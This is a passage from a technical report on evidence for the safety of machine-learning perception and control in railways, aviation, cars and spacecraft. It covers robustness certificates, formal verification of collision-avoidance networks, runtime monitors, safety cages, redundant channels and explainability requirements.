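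Researchers often use "robustness" for what these documents call stability. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that in the AI literature, a model is usually called robust at a particular input if no disturbance in a specified set changes its output. One task EASA (2023) set for its MLEAP research project was to align EASA's definitions with ISO/IEC 24029.

The documents also divide robustness differently. EASA separates generalisation from robustness in adverse conditions, which include rare combinations of conditions, inputs unlike the training data and deliberately misleading inputs. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), separates conditions inside the intended domain from those outside it. It gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, where background noise tests robustness inside the domain and Austrian German tests it outside.

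Stable performance and stable output are different properties. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 obstacles in clear weather and a different 10 of the same 1,000 in fog. It detects 99% of them in both cases, but the fog changed its output for 20 obstacles. A network that outputs "track clear" for every image has completely stable output but never detects an obstacle.

The claim about outputs has a simple formula:

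if ‖d‖ < c, then f(x + d) = f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the network's output and d is a disturbance, a list of changes to the pixels. ‖d‖ is the size of the disturbance, usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The number c is called a certificate. It guarantees that no disturbance smaller than c changes the output for that one image, but not that the output is correct.

A larger certificate is not always safer, because the size of a disturbance can be a poor guide to its importance. In a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.05 is barely visible but has a size of 50. Changing 300 pixels by 0.5 each could add a distant person, yet has a size of only 8.7. If an image of an empty track had a certificate of 10, the network would certainly miss that person.

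### Tests with disturbed inputs

Most evidence of robustness comes from tests. Under the ISO/IEC draft, engineers first list the disturbances that the component may meet and how severe each could be. They can identify these by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into factors such as weather and lighting, or by starting from failures recorded in service. Carmakers search for triggering conditions in a similar way under ISO 21448. The engineers then set and justify a limit on how far performance may drop under each disturbance, and run the same tests with and without the disturbance.

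The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, because they can reinforce each other. For example, a train's detector might miss 1% of obstacles normally, 2% with a dirty lens and 3% at dusk. Adding the two increases gives an expected miss rate of 4% with a dirty lens at dusk, but the true rate could be 15% if the dirt scatters light from the low sun.

Sensor faults need separate tests. A row of dead pixels or blurring degrades the image, and the network may or may not cope. A frozen camera is more dangerous because it supplies a clear but outdated image of the track. A network that looks at one image at a time cannot recognise this fault, so another part of the system has to check that the images are changing.

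Engineers can easily add disturbances by computer, but these may not be realistic. An even grey layer over a photograph does not imitate fog well, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and glows in the headlights. As with simulated pedestrians, engineers therefore need some real images for comparison. Even then, they have tested only a sample of possible fog conditions. According to Part 2 of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires formal analysis.

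### Searching for the worst disturbance

Random noise rarely produces the worst disturbance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network fail. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce one that fools a network that classifies railway signals. People may not notice any difference between the original and altered images.

Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up across many pixels. Suppose a network calculates its score by multiplying each of a million pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 0.001, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.01. If someone instead chooses each change to match the sign of its weight, all the effects add up and the score changes by 10, a thousand times as much, even though each pixel still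 changes by only 0.001. Real networks are more complicated, but small effects can accumulate in them in the same way.

In adversarial testing, engineers use an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest checking, as a first step, whether that change is large enough to make the error understandable. If a person would also misread the altered image, the failure is less worrying. EASA suggests adding the adversarial examples to the training data and retraining the network. This usually makes the network more robust to similar examples, but it can also make it leak more about its training data.

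If a search finds no disturbance that changes the model's output for an image, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might find one. But if it finds, for example, a disturbance of size 1.5 that changes the output, no valid robustness certificate for that image can exceed 1.5.

### Certificates for individual inputs

Randomised smoothing produces certificates by adding noise on purpose. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common output. A small disturbance of the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot easily change the majority. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the majority output for a share p of all possible noisy copies, the certificate is

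c = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network outputs "obstacle" for all 10,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, engineers can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.9997. Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is about 3.43, so the certificate is about 0.25 × 3.43, or 0.86.

This certificate is small, because a disturbance of size 0.86 spread evenly over a million pixels changes each one by less than a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Using a million copies instead of 10,000 would raise the certificate only to about 1.13. More noise would raise it further but could hide distant obstacles. The certificate applies to the majority output, not to the network's output for the original image, so the train would have to run the network many times for every image.

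Lipschitz-bounded networks are faster because they need only one run. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Suppose a network gives each image a single score and reports an obstacle when the score is above zero. If K is 1 and the score is 0.8, a disturbance smaller than 0.8 cannot bring the score down to zero, so the certificate is 0.8. In general, the certificate is the score divided by K.

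For an ordinary network, K is hard to calculate exactly, and the simple upper bound is often very large. If each of ten layers can double a difference in its input, the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the certificate falls to 0.0008. Developers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore train them with a limit on how much each layer can amplify a difference. This can reduce accuracy, since the network may have to react strongly to small details such as a distant person. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider the approach promising and report that it can also improve generalisation and interpretability.

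They also suggest combining the certificate with adversarial testing. If the certificate is 0.8 and the smallest successful attack has a size of 1.5, the true limit lies between the two. In operation, a certificate that is too low could trigger a slower, more exact method, a fallback or a request for human help. This is useful when an image is close to the border between two outputs, but a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object and still have a high certificate.

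### Proofs over a range of inputs

Formal verification can cover every input in a range that engineers choose, such as all combinations of distance and speed within given limits. The engineers write the range and the forbidden outputs as formulas, and a program then tries to prove that no input in the range produces a forbidden output.

Constraint solving searches for a counterexample, an input for which the network fails. Many networks use nodes called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the solver assumes which nodes are passing on their input and which are giving zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations, too many to check one by one. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups. If it finishes, it has either found a counterexample,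 which engineers can examine, or proved that none exists.

Abstract interpretation avoids the search by calculating limits for whole ranges at once. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one node calculates x + 1, another passes on x, and the output is the first minus the second. The first node lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that the output lies between 0 and 2. The output is always 1, but the method does not track that both nodes depend on the same x, so it could not prove that the output is always above 0.4.

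Splitting the range helps. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation limits the output to between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same limits, which proves that the output is above 0.4. With many inputs, however, the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable. Better tools also keep track of some relationships between the nodes, so they need fewer pieces. If a tool of this kind fails to find a proof, the property may still be true.

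*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of such tools on aircraft collision avoidance, which found that none was both complete (able to settle every question) and scalable. EASA considers formal methods promising but, in the current state of research, limited to local evaluations. The annual VNN-COMP competition includes image networks with millions of weights, but its tasks for these networks mostly concern small changes to individual images. The tools cannot yet show that a large detector works throughout an ODD.

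### Collision avoidance: from tables to networks

Aircraft collision avoidance suits formal verification unusually well because the inputs are a few numbers and a table already contains the right answers. Engineers built ACAS X, the planned successor to today's collision warning system for airliners, by dividing possible encounters into a grid and calculating the best advice for each point. ACAS Xa advises climbing or descending, and ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turning.

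These tables are too big for current aircraft computers. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank the table for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 gigabytes, and recent versions of one common flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in a few megabytes, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

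In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the first constraint solver of its type designed for neural networks, and applied it to early ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. They examined ten properties, including that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They showed that proofs about small networks were feasible, but the ten properties left most of the table unchecked, and Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with network size.

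Safety Nets handle the whole table by storing its entries for situations where the network might disagree with it. In a 2021 study that Christensen and colleagues describe, Mathieu Damour and colleagues divided a simplified part of the ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes. A fast abstract interpretation tool checked whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box, and constraint solvers checked the boxes it could not decide. The designers stored the table entries for the boxes that remained unproven. In operation, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the program uses the table entry; otherwise, it uses the network.

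Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which gives horizontal advice, and VCAS, which gives vertical advice. They ran each network on every grid point, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. They also trained the networks on every point, because the list of inputs is complete and the aim is to memorise it. This would be a serious mistake for a network that processes camera images, because the test would not be independent of the training data.

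| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

(One MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.)

The networks thus reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and the correction table supplies the rest. For VCAS, the remaining 2.23% is about 800,000 entries, which take up 99.4% of the combined system's storage. The team estimates that a more compact file format would cut the total from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. On a workstation, each system produced its advice in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

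A better network makes the correction table smaller but does not make the system more correct, because the table corrects every error at a grid point. Christensen and colleagues therefore argue that the generalisation gap is zero, which would satisfy an EASA objective that is hard to meet with statistical bounds. This is true at the grid points, but in flight the network also receives inputs that fall between them.

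The system therefore rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, on average 9 degrees apart, so the true bearing can differ from the rounded one by about 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that error puts the other aircraft nearly 1,600 feet to one side of its assumed position. Advice that is correct for the assumed position may be wrong for the real one. Near the midpoint between two grid points, a tiny measurement error can also change the advice, so exact agreement with the table does not make the system stable.

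The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points instead of rounding. The proof of agreement for the 2021 design covered whole boxes, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds. The DLR team leaves extending its guarantee to continuous ranges for future work.

Real ACAS X systems would also be much larger. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at about 118 knots (200 feet per second), whereas the official standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The team estimates that a grid of similar fineness for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. Agreement with the table proves only that the compression works, so engineers need separate evidence, such as simulations of encounters, that the table's advice is safe.

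### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

A proof or test of the trained model is useful only if the software in the aircraft calculates the same thing. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the first sum has too many digits to store exactly. Subtracting first gives 1. A trained network may perform millions of operations, and the aircraft's compiler may order them differently from the training program.

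In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to control such differences. Under their definition, the software preserves the model's semantics if it still meets every limit that the trained model met in verification. Suppose no weight estimate may be wrong by more than 100 kilograms, and the trained model's largest error in the tests is 92. The software's estimates can then differ from the trained model's by up to 8 kilograms. The team derives similar margins for average errors and other common measures.

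The margin determines how precisely engineers must describe the model. The team defines four levels of description, each adding detail to the one before:

- **Level 0:** the mathematical formulas
- **Level 1:** the number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them
- **Level 2:** the order of every operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials
- **Level 3:** how the hardware stores and rounds each result, so that the software's output matches the trained model's exactly

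The most exact level is the most expensive, but it lets the trained model come closest to its limits. An exact match here means agreement on the samples in a data set. This is still a test, and extending it to every possible input requires an argument that the operations and rounding are the same.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real function, estimating a helicopter's total weight at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so crews rely on a cautious sum of the empty weight, fuel, passengers and cargo. The network uses 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken at 25 moments half a second apart. The team assumes that the function needs design assurance level (DAL) C and requires each estimate to take less than a millisecond.

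For a helicopter with an empty weight of 6 tonnes and a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, the performance requirement allows an average error of 300 kilograms. The stability requirement allows the estimate to change by no more than 4 kilograms if every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. This is meant to keep rounding errors negligible compared with the model's own errors. The robustness requirement, which differs from both ISO's and EASA's definitions, prohibits any input in the permitted range from pushing an intermediate result beyond its specified limits.

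The original network could not meet the robustness requirement because some of its functions had no upper limit. The team replaced them with functions that cut off values outside a fixed range, which also removed slow exponential calculations. The team required the software to match the trained model exactly, and stored the weights separately from the program so that engineers can retrain the model without changing the code. Valot and colleagues tested the software on two targets with different processors and compilers, and judged it suitable for existing avionics computers.

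An image network needs far more computing power, and often special hardware. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) worked on a design for a programmable chip that speeds up such calculations. Daedalean, which develops PilotEye, uses hardware inspired by the same design. The design's usual compiler makes so many complex changes to a network that engineers struggle to trace the final instructions back to the original model, as avionics rules require. The team wrote a simpler compiler that lets engineers inspect the intermediate results at every step. So far, they have used it to run LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s for reading handwritten digits, on simulators of the chip.

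### Properties without a formula

The main objection to formal proof is that someone has to write down what the network must do. This is possible for collision avoidance because the table defines the correct advice for each grid point. It is harder for the helicopter. Valot and colleagues explain that they cannot specify the correct weight for a given set of inputs, so their performance requirement is statistical. It is hardest for a camera, because no formula defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

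Engineers can start from images that people have labelled and use a certificate to extend each label to nearby images. But 10,000 certificates cover only 10,000 small regions, and an image of a person behind a large umbrella may be in none of them. Storing the mistakes, as a Safety Net does, would not work either, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ possible greyscale images of even 10 by 10 pixels.

Engineers can still use proofs to answer narrower questions about a pedestrian detector. For example, they can write a formula for how an image changes with brightness, then try to prove that the network still detects the pedestrian at every brightness from 20% below the original to 20% above it. This proof would be more useful than a certificate for arbitrary pixel changes, because brightness changes happen on the street and do not add or remove a person. A small rotation of the camera also has a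 formula, but heavy rain and unfamiliar clothing do not, so evidence of robustness to those has to come from tests.

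## Evidence from system design: monitors, fallbacks and independent checks

Tests may show that a camera network misses one obstacle in a hundred, and proofs cover only narrow properties of its behaviour. Engineers can also design the rest of the system to reduce the harm from the network's mistakes. A simpler component, which they can specify and verify by conventional methods, checks or overrides the network, and the safety case then depends mainly on that component. Safety Nets for collision avoidance, for example, use a stored table as the trusted component.

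*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a design that relies on a monitor to show that the monitor can detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region and has an effective way to bring it back. Even a perfectly accurate alarm is not enough if it comes too late to brake.

The simpler monitor or fallback also has to meet the strict requirements that the network can't. Under the ECSS rules for spacecraft, software whose failure could be catastrophic can move from category A to category B if there is a safeguard. If the safeguard is also software, it goes into category A. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) does not cover learned components in category A, so a supplier who follows it needs a safeguard for any network whose failure could be catastrophic.

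### The safety cage

The handbook's safety cage is a set of rules, usually in conventional software, that keeps a system out of catastrophic states. Engineers start with a failure modes and effects analysis, a table of the ways each component can fail and the consequences. For each serious failure, they decide what could stop it from spreading, what condition should trigger that response, and which response would restrict the network least. A response may block a command, such as one to raise the pressure in a propellant pipe above its limit, or force an action, such as firing an engine.

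ECSS uses the example of a lunar lander whose network estimates its height and so determines when to fire the engines. If they fire too late, the lander crashes. If they fire too early, it uses more fuel, which it can survive if it has enough in reserve. The cage could work as follows:

1. A conventional algorithm, less precise than the network, estimates the height at the same time.
2. Another program checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data.
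3. A gate compares the two heights. If they are close, the lander uses the network's estimate.
4. If they differ, the gate uses the data check to choose between them, and gives the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the surface.

The engineers also have to decide how early the cage should act. Suppose the lander descends at a steady 30 metres a second and its engines can slow it by 2 metres per second each second. It needs 225 metres to stop, plus 30 if the cage takes a second to react and 10 to allow for error in the trusted height. The cage must act by the time the lander is 265 metres up. A limit of 240 metres would leave too little room to stop, while a limit of 400 would often override the network when it was right and waste fuel.

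In a second example, a spacecraft approaching another in orbit uses a neural network to estimate the distance between them. A Kalman filter, a conventional method that combines past measurements with the laws of motion, calculates the range in which the true distance should lie. If the network's estimate falls outside this range, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors or steer away. The check is simple because spacecraft move predictably, so the filter does not need to analyse images.

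ECSS generally advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network could add new kinds of failure. For category B functions, it also suggests that the cage and the network share as few hardware resources as possible, such as power and memory. ECSS expects better verification methods to eventually let AI functions run without the cage, but formal verification cannot yet make this possible for large image networks.

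### A network that proposes and a controller that checks

The French company CLEARSY applied a similar idea to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how the system finds out how far the track ahead is free:

1. A network looks at an image from one camera and proposes the path of the track.
2. A safety controller, which contains no machine learning, looks for the edges of the rails in an image from a second camera. It searches only along the proposed lines.
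3. The controller checks that the lines fit two parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with curves and slopes that a railway could have.
4. If they do, it calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise, it reports a free distance of zero.

The network does the difficult part, finding the track in a cluttered scene. Checking a proposed track takes only edge detection and geometry. CLEARSY trained the network on just 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. That would be far too low for a safety function, but CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller.

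The main safety property is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. Henon breaks this down into four claims: a path that passes the check is free track, the geometric formulas are correct, the code implements them correctly, and the computer runs the code correctly. Conventional methods suit the last three. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) reports that CLEARSY developed the controller with the B method, in which engineers prove that code matches its specification, and ran it on a safety-grade computer.

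The claim that the path is free track is much weaker. Henon argues that nothing except free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart, but an obstacle can leave both rails visible. On straight track, a child 1.1 metres tall standing midway between the rails would not hide either rail from a central camera 2.5 metres above the ground. A train is also wider than its track, so it could hit a van parked close beside the rails. The controller would need further checks for these cases, and proving its code correct would not reveal that those checks were missing.

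Henon calls the system a proof of concept. It uses only ordinary cameras, and its distance estimates are inaccurate without a zoom. Lecomte likewise writes that industrial use needs further work and that the study did not address full certification. The division of labour is still promising where an answer is easier to check than to find.

### Switching to a backup

When a monitor rejects the network's output, the system needs a replacement, often from an older or simpler controller, such as one that drives more slowly or follows a fixed route. This controller can perform worse than the network as long as it keeps the system safe.

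The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. The taxi in the earlier example needed 31 metres to stop, so a backup that takes control 20 metres from a pedestrian cannot prevent the collision. ECSS also warns that the system may pass through other unsafe states on its way back to a safe one. Engineers therefore have to test the backup from the situations in which it would take over, including difficult ones such as the middle of a turn. They also need a rule for switching back, because the monitor could otherwise switch between the two controllers several times a second when the value it measures is near the threshold.

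Another approach keeps the original controller but gives it more cautious inputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this in simulation on cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car in front. A second model learned how wrong the perception networks tended to be. From each estimate, it produced a set of possible true situations, and the controller acted on the riskiest. If the network estimated that the car ahead was 40 metres away and the set ranged from 30 to 45 metres, the controller would use 30.

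The original system violated the safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and increased travel time by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true situation was probably outside the set that the second model produced. That model is also a neural network, so the design goes against ECSS's advice, and the 12 failures illustrate the reason for it.

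### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for signs that the network is out of its depth. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds and tested one of each on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing:

- An **ODD monitor** checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain. This one used the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors.
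- An **out-of-distribution monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data. This one measured the image's brightness, saturation, edges and overall complexity, and rejected extreme values.
- A **model-scope monitor** looks for signs of an error inside the network. This one compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. The table converts these into shares of the wrong outputs and shares of the correct outputs.

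| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of wrong outputs as of correct ones. The out-of-distribution monitor hardly beat this, and the ODD monitor was only slightly better. With all three monitors in use, the network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted.

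These figures partly understate the ODD monitor's performance, because its job is to reject images from outside the domain even if the network gets them right. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple, and it did better at spotting damaged images. In the heaviest artificial fog, it caught 96% of the wrong outputs but also rejected 94% of the correct ones, so it mostly detected fog rather than errors. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the wrong outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

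Checking a network's output against known geometry looks more promising. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network marks the four corners of the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each. The system then calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the corners, and uses them to predict where the corners should appear. If the differences are too large for the estimated uncertainties, the system rejects the result.

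Four corners give eight numbers, two each. Determining the aircraft's position and attitude takes six, which leaves two for checking whether the corners are consistent with one another. In one typical error, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When the researchers introduced this error into all their validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones.

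The check misses errors that are consistent across all the corners. For example, a network that marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size would give a plausible position for the wrong runway. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated. The network must also estimate its uncertainty accurately, because if it is overconfident, the system raises so many alerts that it may become unusable.

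Monitors can do much better with more regular data. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes INDRA, a detector that looks for cyberattacks in the messages between a car's computers. It detected more than 80% of many types of attack with a false alarm rate below 1%. These messages follow repetitive patterns, so an unusual one is suspicious. Almost every camera image is new in some way, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference matters.

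### Redundant sensors and networks

Engineers can also run two or more channels in parallel and brake if any of them detects an obstacle. Suppose each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause that affects both. The probability becomes

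0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴, or about one in 10,000.

The shared failures make the pair about 100 times worse. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the common cause would make all three fail.

Ordinary difficult conditions, such as fog, are enough of a common cause to make failures coincide. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, and each channel misses a tenth of the obstacles in fog and none in clear weather. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, both miss the obstacle in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, which is again one in 10,000.

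In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov cite an example from another industry, the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. They identify the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps.

There is little evidence that networks trained on similar data are independent. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), from HTW Berlin, combines three networks that find the train's track, each with a different architecture. All three learned from the same pool of images and receive the same camera picture. The system multiplies its confidence by the average overlap between their answers. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.5 give 0.45, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.56, so the train would slow down or stop.

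Disagreement among the three networks is useful evidence that at least one is wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a gap in the shared data could mislead all three. Two of the networks performed almost identically on average, though this does not show whether they failed on the same images. The team set the threshold where its curves for quality and availability crossed, so a railway would still have to derive a threshold from its own hazard analysis.

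Using different types of sensor gives a stronger argument for independence. Fog affects a camera far more than a radar, and darkness does not affect a radar. But two sensors can still share a power supply, a faulty mounting or a dirty cover, and engineers may have used the camera images to label the radar data. Whatever the design, the most direct evidence is a count of how often both channels miss the same obstacle. By the 3/n rule, supporting a joint miss rate of one in a million would take 3 million varied encounters without a joint miss, so multiplying the two channels' separate test results is not enough to justify that figure.

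### Where there is a safe state, and where there is not

A monitor is most useful when the system can simply stop. The options vary widely between the four sectors:

| Situation | Fallback | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Train between stations | Brake to a stop | Delays, and possible falls if the braking is hard |
| Car on a motorway | Slow down and pull over | Delay, or a rear-end collision if the car stops in its lane |
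| Satellite in a stable orbit | Enter safe mode: point the solar panels at the Sun, suspend most work and wait for instructions | Hours or days of lost work |
| Lander close to the surface | Use a backup height estimate or fire the engines early | Fuel |
| Aircraft on approach | Use other navigation equipment, or climb away and try again | Fuel, delay and extra work for the crew |

For a train, false alarms mainly cause delays, but even a low error rate per image can cause frequent stops. If a monitor checked ten camera images a second, wrongly rejected one in 10,000 and stopped the train each time, it would cause 3.6 false stops an hour. If each stop lasted five minutes, the train would lose 18 minutes of every hour. Limiting false stops to one per 1,000 hours would require a monitor that wrongly rejects at most one image in 36 million.

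Waiting for several rejections in a row filters out isolated errors, but it delays the response to real problems. A train at 80 km/h travels about 11 metres in half a second. Stopping isn't always safe. In the French authority's smoke example, the train speeds up to get past the fire.

An aircraft on approach cannot stop. An airliner 60 metres above the runway, descending at a normal rate, is about 16 seconds from touchdown. The crew can still climb away, but they need time to react, and they keep sinking until the aircraft responds. If fog forced them to climb away, the next approach may fail for the same reason. A lander can hover, but only briefly, because hovering uses propellant. Over the Moon, a one-tonne lander with a typical engine burns about half a kilogram per second.

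In these cases, an alarm is not enough, because a backup has to take over from the network. There must be separate evidence that the backup can land the craft or take it to safety, even in the conditions that made the network fail. This is a much stronger requirement than stopping a train, so a design that works on the railway may be of little use during a landing approach.

### When no simple checker exists

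This strategy depends on a checker simpler than the network, and for perception there may not be one. To confirm that the road is clear, a checker has to recognise pedestrians in every kind of clothing, light and weather, as the network does. If engineers could write a simple program for this, they would not need the network. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks. A checker that contains its own network needs the same evidence as the network it checks, and *Safety Case Templates* warns that AI in the checker may make its behaviour unverifiable.

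A checker can often be given an easier task than the network it checks. A laser scanner can detect something solid in a train's path without classifying it as a person or a tree. The runway check only has to test whether four points fit a known shape, and the spacecraft's filter needs only a limit on how far the target could have moved. Where stopping is safe, the checker can also be set much more conservatively than the network, so that it rejects anything it cannot confirm.

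An imperfect checker can still make a system more reliable. If a detector misses one obstacle in 100 and a separate checker catches 90% of those misses, the system misses one in 1,000. Engineers would have to measure the 90% on obstacles that the detector missed, since these are likely to be harder than average for the checker too.

This answer works well for track geometry and spacecraft motion, but less well for pedestrians. A taxi that braked for every solid object would stop for a drifting plastic bag, and a scanner cannot detect whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore combines layers of protection with assurance of the AI-based perception itself. For a pedestrian detector, part of the safety claim must depend on the network, and that part still needs statistical evidence.

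## Explainability: what is required, for whom, and whether explanations hold up

Tests can measure how often a pedestrian detector fails, and monitors can limit the harm, but neither shows why the network missed a particular person. Engineers want to know why so they can correct the fault, and investigators want to know after a collision. Much of the explainability that regulators ask for is easier to provide, because logs and documents are enough. Some methods try to show which parts of an input led to an output. Engineers find them useful for debugging, but experiments have shown that some of these methods produce explanations that depend little on the network they are meant to explain.

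### Explicability and explainability

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list explicability as one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Explicability means being open about what a system is for and what it can do, and explaining its decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases it suggested other measures, such as traceability, audits and clear information about what the system can do.

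Explainability is a property of the system itself. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, under which a system is explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people understand. A railway could therefore largely achieve explicability by publishing its camera's purpose, operational design domain (ODD) and measured miss rate, even if no one could explain why the network classified a shadow as a person.

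EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA added "reliable" after its 2021 draft, which specified only understandable and relevant information, according to *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* by the NASA researcher Brat. The addition matters because an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

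European law gives people few rights to an explanation in transport. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation, but it exempts the category that includes road traffic management.

### What engineers and certifiers need

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability is the "information required to make an ML model interpretable for the users", here meaning engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operational explainability is "understandable information for the end user on how the system came to its results". The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that Proposed Issue 03 keeps this distinction.

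For development, the applicant lists everyone other than the end user who needs explanations and describes their roles, expertise and needs. The explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias in the model, and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant then chooses methods, which can explain the model as a whole or a single output.

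For neural networks that process images, EASA refers applicants to *CoDANN II*, its 2021 study with Daedalean. The study's methods include finding the images that most strongly activate part of a network and drawing heat maps of the image areas that influenced an output. EASA calls these methods illustrative. It expects more explanation for more critical systems but sets no threshold for how much is enough.

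Unintended behaviour can be hard to find by testing alone. Suppose nearly every van in the training images for a runway camera had a flashing yellow beacon. The network might learn to detect the beacon and miss a van whose beacon is off. If the test images came from the same airports, the measured miss rate would be low. Heat maps centred on the beacon would give the engineers a reason to test the network on vans without a flashing beacon.

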